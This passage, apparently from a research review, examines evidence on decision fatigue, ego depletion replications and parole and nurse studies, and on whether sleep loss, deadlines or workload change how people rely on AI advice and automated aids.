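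Marcoccia and colleagues measured suspended judgement, which is different from risk propensity. Whether people decline to answer depends on how certain they feel as well as how willing they are to take risks, so even a gambler may decline if she has no idea. To find out whether AI also makes people more willing to gamble, experimenters could compare equally confident people with and without AI advice. If those with AI advice still declined less often, confidence alone could not explain the difference.

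## Does making many decisions wear down judgement?

Making many decisions may wear down judgement, but the evidence is weak, and any effect within an ordinary working day is probably small. People feel tired after hours of mental work. Showing that they then decide differently is harder, because the cases a judge or nurse sees late in the day often differ from the earlier ones. The study that best guarded against this problem found no convincing sign of decision fatigue.

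### A limited resource or a rising cost

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of a theory of self-control. In 1998, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and called its temporary exhaustion *ego depletion*. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (2018) compares willpower in this theory to a muscle that tires with use. If weighing options uses the same resource, a long run of decisions should leave less of it for the next one.

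Many researchers now prefer to explain mental effort in terms of what people give up by concentrating on one thing instead of others. The unpleasant feeling of effort may reflect that loss. On this account, tired people can still think hard, but they are less willing to.

Suppose the woman with the savings would gain £20 on average by checking the chatbot's recommendation. If the effort bothers her as much as losing £10 in the morning and £30 in the evening, she will check in the morning but not in the evening. If she would gain £200, she will check at either time. On the simplest version of the resource theory, she would check badly in the evening however much was at stake. But the two theories are hard to tell apart in practice, because people could also save a dwindling resource for the decisions that matter most.

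Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, used an economic theory called *rational inattention* to derive predictions from the idea that fatigue makes mental effort more burdensome. In this theory, people gather information until more of it is no longer worth the effort. Tired people should therefore stop sooner and rely more on what they already believed. For example, a tired nurse on a telephone helpline should ask fewer questions and give callers her usual rating more often.

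### Other ways to be tired or hurried

Several other conditions can affect decisions in similar ways, and a study of decision fatigue has to separate them.

| Condition | Cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Many earlier decisions | People who have worked equally long but made more or fewer decisions |
| Time on task | A long spell of the same work | People who have made equally many decisions over a longer or shorter time |
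| Sleep loss | Too little sleep | The first decision of the day after a short night and after a full one |
| Cognitive load | The demands of the present task | An easy and a hard case for the same rested person |
| Time pressure | A deadline | The same case with and without a deadline |

Field studies can rarely make the first two comparisons, because people who have made more decisions have usually also worked longer. Boredom and low motivation make the cause harder to identify, since a bored person may also stop trying. A rest break can relieve several of these conditions at once, so an improvement after lunch doesn't by itself show that decision fatigue was the cause.

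### Large tests of ego depletion

*Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the two steps usually used in ego depletion experiments. Some participants first do a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is blue. Others do an easy version in which the words and colours match. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

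In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their earlier meta-analysis of published experiments found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. This means a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time. But another team found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and after correcting for this, it estimated an effect close to zero.

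Laboratories then began to run the experiment together, with plans registered in advance. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which means a depleted person would do worse than one who was not depleted about 51% of the time.

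Two later projects used different tasks. Dang and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 participants in 12 laboratories. The effect rose to 0.16 when they excluded people who might have answered at random. Vohs and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a non-significant effect of 0.06. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30.

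Englert and Bertrams argue that the 36-laboratory project is evidence neither for nor against ego depletion. An experiment can't detect depletion if the first task doesn't deplete anyone, and Vohs and colleagues did find a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue. But that finding came from an exploratory analysis, and some participants may have reported more fatigue because they were struggling with the second task.

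After these tests, the early estimate of 0.62 is not credible. But the first task in these experiments is usually short, while a nurse or a judge works for hours. The results are therefore strong evidence against the original theory, but weaker evidence against the claim that decisions change over a working day.

### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for that claim comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, in three sessions separated by food breaks. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate recovered to about its starting level after a break.

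Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges took the easier option of refusing requests, which left things as they were. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and approvals 7.4, and the written verdicts for refusals were about half as long. The number of cases a judge had heard predicted the rulings better than the time elapsed. This is only weak evidence that making decisions, rather than the passing of time, was the cause, because the two measures were closely correlated (0.72). The researchers did not measure fatigue, and the breaks included food as well as rest.

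Their conclusion holds only if the order of cases had nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but they did not report whether it was still as steep, as Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*.

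Glöckner also showed that much of the decline could occur even if the judge never tired. Approvals take longer than rejections, so a judge who avoids starting long cases just before lunch will put off more cases that would end in approval. In Glöckner's simulation, 36% of cases deserve approval. When five minutes remain in the session, only 12% of the cases that deserve approval would fit, compared with 46% of the others. Approvals would then make up about 13% of the cases that fit, even if cases came in random order and the judge was perfectly consistent.

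This requires the judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues report that they knew no details of it beforehand. Glöckner estimates that the mechanism could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, which is less than the drop in the real data. The mechanism also doesn't easily explain why the first prisoners of the day did so well.

Two of the original researchers later helped analyse new data from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker decline in the parole rate, from about 60% to about 30%, in 804 rulings. With other case characteristics held constant, each later position in a session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The two declines are not strictly comparable because the new analysis leaves out postponed decisions, which the original counted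 as refusals.

Prisoners who appeared later again had lawyers less often, but this did not seem to explain the decline, and the other 11 characteristics the researchers checked did not vary reliably with position. The researchers also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. Some effect of position therefore probably remains. Decision fatigue could be the cause, but Meier and colleagues name hunger and mood as other possible causes. It is also unclear whether other courts have the same problem. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes a study of 39,157 bail and pretrial release decisions in which the effects were small and inconsistent.

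### How a changing mix of cases imitates fatigue

The dispute about the judges is an example of a wider problem, in which a change in the mix of cases can look like a change in judgement. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who call a helpline in the morning are seriously ill, and 40 of every 100 in the evening. At both times of day, a nurse gives the highest urgency rating to half of the seriously ill callers and to 5% of the others. She will therefore give that rating to 14% of all callers in the morning and 23% in the evening. Someone who saw only those percentages might conclude that she becomes more cautious as she tires, although her judgement has not changed.

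Andersson and colleagues found this kind of pattern at 1177, a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. The share of calls given the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% around 8 a.m. to 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. They consider this weak evidence of fatigue because different people call at different hours, partly depending on when local clinics are open.

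People can also choose the order of their own work. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. The forecasts became less accurate as an analyst issued more of them in a day, but analysts also tended to deal with important firms first, so their later forecasts tended to be about less important ones.

To rule out such explanations, researchers need tired and fresh people to judge the same mix of cases at the same time. At 1177, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and calls go to whichever nurse is available, in close to random order. During the overlap, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Each nurse worked both kinds of shift at different times, which reduces the risk of comparing cautious nurses with bold ones. The morning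 nurses had probably also got up earlier. If this affected their decisions, it should have made a fatigue effect easier to find.

### Two studies of telephone nurses

An earlier study of a similar helpline in Scotland did find evidence of fatigue. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) examined how often nurses arranged for callers to see another health professional the same day, which is the safest decision but also the most expensive.

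| | Allan and colleagues | Andersson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | About 4,000 | 231,076 in total; 9,648 in the shift comparison and 3,794 in the break comparison |
| Nurses | 150 | 174 in total; 143 and 75 in the comparisons |
| Outcome | Referral to another professional the same day | Urgency rating from 0 to 4, and how often nurses gave their own most common rating |
| Since the last break | Odds of referral rose by 5.5% per call | No increase in either outcome before breaks |
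| Since the start of the shift | No significant relation | No clear difference between tired and fresh nurses |

In the Scottish study, the odds of a referral rose by 49% on average between the end of one break and the start of the next. If a nurse referred half of her callers just after a break, she would refer about 60% just before the next one.

Andersson and colleagues used earlier data from the same service to plan their tests, which they registered before they had access to the new calls. Tired nurses at the end of the morning shift rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent than fresh nurses did (95% interval −0.002 to 0.102). Any effect is therefore unlikely to exceed about 0.15 of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings were 0.04 standard deviations lower before breaks than after them, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

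They also report that in all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. This overstates the evidence from the shift comparison. The ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers consider possible, and they allowed for effects of 10 points or more on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. A small effect fits that assumption badly, so the data seem to favour no effect. If the researchers had assumed effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size they had designed the study to detect, the ratio for urgency in the shift comparison would be close to 1, favouring neither side. The two tests around breaks would still favour no effect by about 10 to 1 or more.

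The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found a clear change over the whole shift, so their results differ only on breaks. The Swedish study's break comparison used about as many calls as the Scottish study, so it has no advantage in size on that point.

The Swedish comparison was also less able to detect an effect that builds up call by call. Suppose a nurse takes seven calls between breaks and becomes more cautious at the Scottish rate. Her odds of referring a caller would be 38% higher on the seventh call than on the first. But Andersson and colleagues compared the five calls before a break with the five calls after it. For this nurse, these would be calls three to seven and calls one to five, so the odds would differ by only about 11%. The researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork.

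The studies also measured different outcomes. A nurse who changed her decisions only for borderline callers could send more people to a doctor the same day without changing her average urgency rating much. The Swedish nurses also used software that guided them through the caller's symptoms, which may have kept their decisions steady.

The Scottish result could have a cause other than fatigue. Nurses may go longest without a break when the helpline is busiest, and callers at those times may be sicker. Comparing calls just before and just after a break reduces this problem. The finding is plausible, but it needs a preregistered test with the same outcome before anyone relies on it.

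### Doctors and other health professionals

Many other studies of health workers have reported signs of decision fatigue. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the quantitative tests gave evidence of decision fatigue. If the effect did not exist and the tests were sound, only about 5% should have reached statistical significance by chance. But a changing mix of cases can produce significant results in many studies even without decision fatigue, and researchers may be less likely to publish tests without a significant result.

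Researchers also disagree about what counts as fatigue. They have interpreted both a rise in antibiotic prescriptions and a fall in prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, as signs that doctors were tired. Either can be the easier choice in its setting, but if almost any change over the day can count as fatigue, finding a change is weak evidence. Maier, Powell and colleagues propose defining decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier ones accumulates. Under that definition, researchers would have to show that a decision took less effort, not just that it came late in the day.

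*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why a very large sample doesn't solve these problems. The study covered 2,012,297 appointments with 317 doctors who treated Israeli soldiers. The table shows how often the doctors made each decision in the hour starting at the given time.

| Decision | 8:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
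| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from particular duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Antibiotics for respiratory infections | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Spinal X-ray for lower back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Gutman and colleagues attribute the changes in the first three rows to decision fatigue. Exemptions and emergency referrals partly returned to their morning levels after lunch, as one would expect if a break helped. But the researchers had no data on how ill the soldiers were or how busy the doctors were. Soldiers who feel too ill to work may see a doctor first thing in the morning, which would explain why sick leave was most common then.

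The last two rows each cover patients with a single diagnosis, and neither shows a consistent trend. Gutman and colleagues chose the decisions in these rows because earlier research suggested they were sensitive to fatigue. Patients with the same diagnosis should differ less from hour to hour than patients in general, so the contrast suggests that much of the change in the other rows came from differences between patients rather than from doctors' fatigue.

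### How much confidence the concept deserves

Decision fatigue is somewhat credible as a description of how people feel, but much less so as a general explanation of what they decide. Andersson and colleagues designed their study to detect an effect half as large as one that some of them had earlier reported for orthopaedic surgeons, who scheduled operations for about 40% of their first patients and 20% of their last. Even an effect half that large would probably have been visible among the nurses. There could still be a smaller effect, or one that appears only in certain jobs, after unusually long shifts, or when people can cut their effort unnoticed.

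The parole rulings remain the best evidence of a sizeable effect, but nobody has shown that fatigue from making decisions causes it. Time of day is therefore a poor measure of fatigue in research on AI advice. To test whether fatigue changes how much people rely on AI advice, experimenters would have to randomly assign people to tiring or easy work, check that the tiring work tired them, and then give both groups the same advice.

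## Do tired or hurried people lean more on AI, and does AI tire them?

A night without sleep made students give more weight to other people's estimates, but it made users of an automated aid check its diagnoses more thoroughly. A deadline made people less accurate but did not clearly make them accept more wrong answers from a chatbot. No study seems to have tested whether making many decisions in a row makes people rely more on AI. Some workers say that AI tires them, especially if they oversee several tools, but the main evidence for this is a single survey.

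### Two opposite predictions

Suppose the woman with the savings reads the chatbot's recommendation at eleven at night, after a long day. Checking the fund's fees and past losses would take her half an hour. She might accept the recommendation to avoid the effort. Or she might check more carefully than she would in the morning, because she knows she makes mistakes when tired.

Knowing that she is tired could also make her rely on the chatbot more. Her judgement is worse at night and the chatbot's is not, so if she can't check its answer, it makes sense to give it more weight. If she can check, she has another way to protect herself. The effect of tiredness may therefore depend on whether the task allows checking, which differs between the two main experiments on sleep loss.

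Both experiments kept people awake, which affects attention and memory whether or not people have been making decisions. Neither tested decision fatigue, whose existence is in doubt.

### Advice that people could not check

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 96 students. The researchers kept 46 of them awake all night without caffeine and let the other 50 sleep normally at home. Wrist monitors confirmed who had slept. In the morning, the sleepless students rated their mental fatigue at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.7 for the rested students.

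The students then estimated the flight distances between 30 pairs of European cities. After each estimate, they saw one from one of two advisers and could revise their own. The researchers described the advisers as earlier participants who had ranked 7th and 52nd out of 100 for accuracy. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average, and the weaker adviser's by 55%.

| | Rested | Sleepless |
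|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, better adviser | 47% | 53% |
| Weight of advice, weaker adviser | 22% | 34% |
| Fall in average error, better adviser | 19.9 points | 26.9 points |
| Fall in average error, weaker adviser | 8.3 points | 4.7 points |

Overall, the sleepless students moved 43% of the way towards the advice and the rested students 34%. The difference was clear for the weaker adviser, but for the better one it was small enough to be due to chance.

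The rested students probably gave the mediocre adviser too little weight, so the sleepless students' heavier reliance on that adviser may not mean they were easily led. The rested students' first estimates were off by 46%, only slightly less than the adviser's, and the sleepless students' were off by 52%. If the errors were independent, weighting each estimate by its precision would give the weaker adviser about 41% of the weight for a rested student and 47% for a sleepless one. Both groups gave the adviser less weight than this, but the sleepless group came closer.

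Giving more weight to the advice didn't help the sleepless students when the adviser was weaker. Their errors fell by less than the rested students' did, though that difference could be chance. With the better adviser, they gained more from the advice and ended up about as accurate as the rested students (average errors of 23.0% and 23.6%).

Häusser and colleagues suggest that the sleepless students may have used advice to make up for poorer judgement. They also suggest that tired people resist social influence less. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not measure confidence.

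The experiments also did not test AI advice. The students believed the estimates came from other people, and someone who defers to a person when tired may not defer to a machine. The students saw only a number, with no argument to read and nothing to look up.

### An aid that people could check

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, which controlled conditions such as oxygen and pressure. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. For half of the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The students could open the system's readings to check the diagnosis. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it.

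Each student worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the night session first. At night they took longer before ordering a repair (22.7 seconds, compared with 19.6 during the day) and opened more of the readings needed to verify the diagnosis (97%, compared with 92%).

Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. If sleep loss made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

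Checking seems to explain the difference. Among the daytime students, those who caught the error had opened every relevant reading, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 62% of them on average. The seven also checked less and less as the session went on, after a long series of correct diagnoses.

The main result rests on one wrong diagnosis per person. The conditions also favoured caution, because the students had been warned before their first session to check the diagnoses and had time to do so. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the effect may be limited to quiet work, where people need something to do to stay awake. The aid also predates current AI. It named a fault from a known set, and the students could check it with a few readings. A chatbot's financial advice can be much harder to verify.

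The two experiments' results are compatible if tired people use whatever means they have to avoid mistakes. The students estimating distances could only decide how much to trust the adviser, while those supervising the life-support system could inspect the evidence. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same tired people the same advice with and without a way to check it.

### Can tired people tell that they are tired?

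People can compensate for tiredness only if they notice its effects. Häusser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's confidence fell along with their performance when they lacked sleep. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) found less reassuring results among 36 US service members who searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects during more than 24 hours awake. In three of the four sessions, software highlighted possible targets, sometimes wrongly.

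When participants used the software, their detection accuracy held steady as they stayed awake longer. But their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Their trust may have fallen because they had seen more of its false alarms, since people who had been awake longer had also used it longer.

Milder tiredness also seems to lead to more checking. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people on the same life-support simulator at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up all night. The 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to verify the aid's first wrong diagnosis than the correct one before it, while the 5 p.m. group did not.

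The extra checking did not detectably improve their repairs. Across both groups, 17% of repairs were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right. People can check more and still miss the error, so an experiment that records only how much they check may make tired people look safer than they are.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

A deadline limits how much people can think, even when they aren't tired. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the reasoning puzzles with the unreliable chatbot. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the others had no time limit. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

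| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Share of puzzles on which they consulted it | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Share of its right answers they followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Share of its wrong answers they followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline lowered accuracy by about 13 points with the chatbot and 14 without it. Hurried people did not consult the chatbot more often, perhaps because typing a question and reading the reply also took time. When they did consult it, they followed its wrong answers about as often as people without a limit. The rate at which they followed its right answers fell more, perhaps partly because some people ran out of time and the researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. The researchers found no statistically reliable sign that the deadline changed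 how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Yet when Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, they concluded that time pressure increased cognitive surrender, the uncritical adoption of an AI's answers. The pooled analysis reaches a different result because it sorts responses to wrong answers into three groups. The approximate shares, worked out from the changes they report, are:

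| Response to a wrong answer from the chatbot | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong | 6% | 14% |

The published odds ratio for surrender under time pressure, 3.19, appears to compare only how often people adopted a wrong answer with how often they corrected it. They adopted it about 4.2 times as often as they corrected it without time pressure (76/18), and about 12.9 times as often under time pressure (80/6.2). The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 3.1, close to the published value.

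Most of that increase comes from the second row. The share of people who adopted the wrong answer rose by only about four points, while the share who found the right one fell by two-thirds. Many hurried people still rejected the chatbot's answer but could not find the correct one. The result is therefore better evidence that hurry impairs people's reasoning than that it makes them accept more advice. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

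The 80% in this table does not match the 72.3% in the earlier one, so the two analyses must have treated some responses differently, perhaps those for puzzles that timed out.

Correct advice from a chatbot can more than make up for a deadline. People who had 30 seconds and used the chatbot on at least two puzzles got 71% right when its advice was correct, compared with 47% for people who worked on their own without a time limit. When the advice was wrong, the chatbot users got 12% right. They chose to use the chatbot, so they may already have differed from the others.

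In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. The experiment did not assign people to decide slowly or quickly, so it does not establish whether giving people more time would change how much they rely on AI. Some may have taken longer because they already doubted it.

### Hard decisions

Hard decisions may increase over-reliance even in rested people. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) studied this with researchers in Munich and Turkey in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. The 34 participants named the object in 240 blurred images, choosing from four options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and answered again. The AI was right 80% of the time.

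Participants wore electrode caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity. The researchers sorted each person's decisions into low and high workload using the balance between two frequency bands, one that tends to strengthen with mental effort and one that tends to weaken. The sorting matched the images' expected difficulty in 79% of the easy and hard cases.

When the AI was wrong, people were much less likely to rely on their own answers if workload was high. The odds of correct self-reliance were about a tenth as high as under low workload, so someone who resisted 80% of misleading advice on easy images would resist about 29% on hard ones. Their readiness to accept helpful advice did not change significantly. They therefore became worse at choosing when to follow the AI, rather than following it more whether it was right or wrong.

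Part of the fall may come from how the researchers adapted the measure of self-reliance. With four options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. When this happened, the researchers counted switching to the AI's answer as over-reliance, but left out trials where the person kept their own answer.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 easy and 100 hard images, and someone switches to its answer half the time, however hard the image is. Suppose also that when she is wrong too, her own answer differs from the AI's.

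| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 90 | 40 |
| Kept the right answer | 45 | 20 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Switched from one wrong answer to another | 5 | 30 |
| Self-reliance score | 45/95 = 47% | 20/70 = 29% |

Her score falls by 18 points even though her habit has not changed. The published fall is larger than in this example, so the measure probably doesn't explain all of it. But hard images would have lowered the score even if workload had no effect on reliance.

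On low-workload decisions, people using the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On high-workload decisions, they were more accurate than they had been without the AI but less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. The over-reliance on hard images was therefore a smaller problem than it seems from the scores.

This experiment raised workload by using ambiguous images, which also gave people good reason to doubt their own answers. Experimenters could isolate the effect of workload by keeping the images the same and having some participants remember a long number while they answer.

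In a larger trial now under way, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, Cao (2026) plans to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight reasoning tasks each. The tasks are easy or difficult, and the AI recommendations are right or wrong. Cao registered the trial in August 2026. It is due to end in February 2027 and has no published results yet. Because Cao also varies workload through task difficulty, the trial will have the same problem separating the effect of mental demand from that of reasonable self-doubt.

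### Nobody seems to have varied the number of decisions

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, varied how many decisions people had already made and then measured their reliance on AI. The claim that decision fatigue makes people follow AI therefore extrapolates from research on sleep loss, deadlines and difficult tasks.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), a review, comes closest to making the claim about working life. It says people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. But by the end of a shift, people have both worked long hours and made many decisions, so even a clear effect would not show that the decisions caused it.

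In an experiment on this, participants should make the tiring decisions without the AI, so that everyone starts using its advice with the same amount of experience with it. Otherwise, those who make more decisions also learn more about the AI, and a long run of correct advice can produce the same behaviour as fatigue. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had gradually checked less during the day, when they were alert.

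### "AI brain fry"

The best-known evidence that AI tires people comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, published in the *Harvard Business Review* as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, defined "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity".

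Of the workers who used AI, 14% (at most about 208 people) said they had experienced "brain fry". According to Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked*, the share was highest in marketing, software development, human resources, finance and IT. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that workers who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple AI agents were most at risk. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, so its user spends more time supervising and less time doing the work.

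According to The National CIO Review's *Brain Fry*, workers reported less burnout where AI had reduced the time they spent on routine tasks. Burnout usually means lasting exhaustion with one's job, while brain fry may pass after a night's sleep. The same worker could therefore have less burnout and more brain fry, for example if AI spared her dull paperwork but left her with five agents to supervise.

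The 14% figure is hard to interpret because the definition includes the cause. To answer yes, workers had to decide that AI had tired them, but they might have been just as tired after a day of meetings and spreadsheets. They also reported only whether this had ever happened, so the figure doesn't measure how often it does.

Bedard and colleagues link brain fry to more errors, more decision fatigue and a stronger intention to quit. These links may not be causal. Bedard told Axios that the researchers had seen brain fry in people regarded as high performers. Such people may use more AI tools because they have more work, and the extra work would tire them with or without AI. The survey also relied on workers' own reports, so its finding on "decision fatigue" is evidence that they felt worn out by decisions, but not that their decisions got worse.

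A small amount of AI advice doesn't seem to add to the strain of a task. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, participants' ratings of how demanding the task was did not detectably differ between those who saw AI advice, AI advice with its reasoning, human advice or no advice. Their positive mood declined by similar amounts in all four groups. The experiment tested one kind of task in one session, so it can't rule out fatigue from supervising several agents all week.

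### Alerts and long watches

Many AI systems give advice by raising an alert, for instance about a suspicious payment. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many of them. It arises because alerts about rare events are mostly false, even if the system is good.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A system flags nine of these and 2% of the legitimate ones, or about 200. A bank employee then has about 209 alerts to check, and only about 4% of them are fraud. Checking them at five minutes each takes more than 17 hours. If she dismisses them all unread, she will be right about 96% of the time but miss all nine frauds the system caught.

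Even a well-rested employee could stop trusting alerts after learning that most are false, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated drone, in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system with many false alarms. In another, people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on hard ones. Rest should help an employee who is tired of alerts, but one who has learned to distrust them needs a system with fewer false alarms.

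Alert fatigue leads to under-reliance, whereas tired people are predicted to over-rely on advice by accepting it to save effort. Both can result from wanting to avoid work, because the easiest response depends on the system. A tired person may accept a recommendation or dismiss an alert if doing so takes one click. Researchers studying fatigue and reliance therefore have to record which response takes less effort.

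Watching a system that rarely fails is tiring in a different way. The watcher has little to do but must stay attentive, which vigilance research has found to be hard and stressful. Clegg and colleagues found that time of day affected vigilance in a second task, where people had to notice a red light while doing several other things. When one of the other tasks was difficult, they noticed the light 85% of the time at 5 p.m. and 64% at 5 a.m. They did about as well at either hour on most of the more engaging tasks.

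More accurate AI could make this problem worse. Someone who reviews 100 answers a day will encounter 20 errors if the AI is 80% accurate and only one if it is 99% accurate. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people who search for rare targets tend to give up too early. The reviewer of the better AI may therefore miss a larger share of its errors, although it makes far fewer.

### Less work is not always less tiring

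Automation can also relieve fatigue. Long flights used to require a pilot's continuous attention, and the resulting mental fatigue threatened safety. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) gives this as one reason autopilots improved safety. But the benefit depends on what people do with the effort they save.

Workload is how demanding a task is at the moment, while fatigue builds up over time. Suppose a loan officer needs 20 minutes to assess an application alone and five minutes with an AI. If she still handles 20 applications a day, she saves five hours. If her employer raises the number to 80, she works as long as before and makes four times as many decisions. She may go home more tired, even though each application is less work. An experiment that measures workload on a single application would not detect any such fatigue.

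Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment also shows that an aid can make up for people's tiredness without removing it, so good performance is a poor sign that they are rested. Students whose aid carried out repairs dealt with faults as quickly at night as during the day, but at night they rated the work as more effortful and reacted more slowly on a side task. When the researchers switched the aid off for the final 40 minutes, these students had much more trouble at night than during the day.

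These effects could form a cycle in which tired people rely more on AI, spend more of their day supervising it, and become more tired. Nobody appears to have shown that this happens, and the evidence for each step is weak. Sleep loss made people check an automated aid more, and the link between supervising AI and fatigue comes from workers' own accounts. The cycle could also stop itself, since someone who accepts advice without checking it saves effort and may be less tired afterwards. To test for the cycle, researchers would have to follow the same workers for weeks and measure how tired they were each day and how much wrong advice they accepted.

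## Does understanding AI change how people rely on it?

Understanding AI probably changes how people rely on it, but the direction seems to depend on how researchers define understanding. People who score lower on tests of AI knowledge say they are keener to use AI. But in an experiment across nine countries, people with some background in AI changed their answers after AI advice slightly more often than people with none. There is better evidence that knowing the subject of the advice protects people from wrong advice. These studies offer no good test of whether understanding AI changes the effect of trust, risk propensity or fatigue.

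### Four kinds of understanding

Researchers use "understanding" or "literacy" to mean at least four things, and each could make the woman with the savings rely more or less on the chatbot.

| Kind | Why she might rely more | Why she might rely less |
|---|---|---|
| Tested knowledge of AI | She knows which tasks chatbots do well | She knows that they can invent facts |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | She is sure she would notice a mistake | She is sure she has found one |
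| Frequency of use | Asking has become a habit | She has seen it make mistakes |
| Knowledge of finance | She recognises a sound recommendation | She recognises a bad one, or has her own answer |

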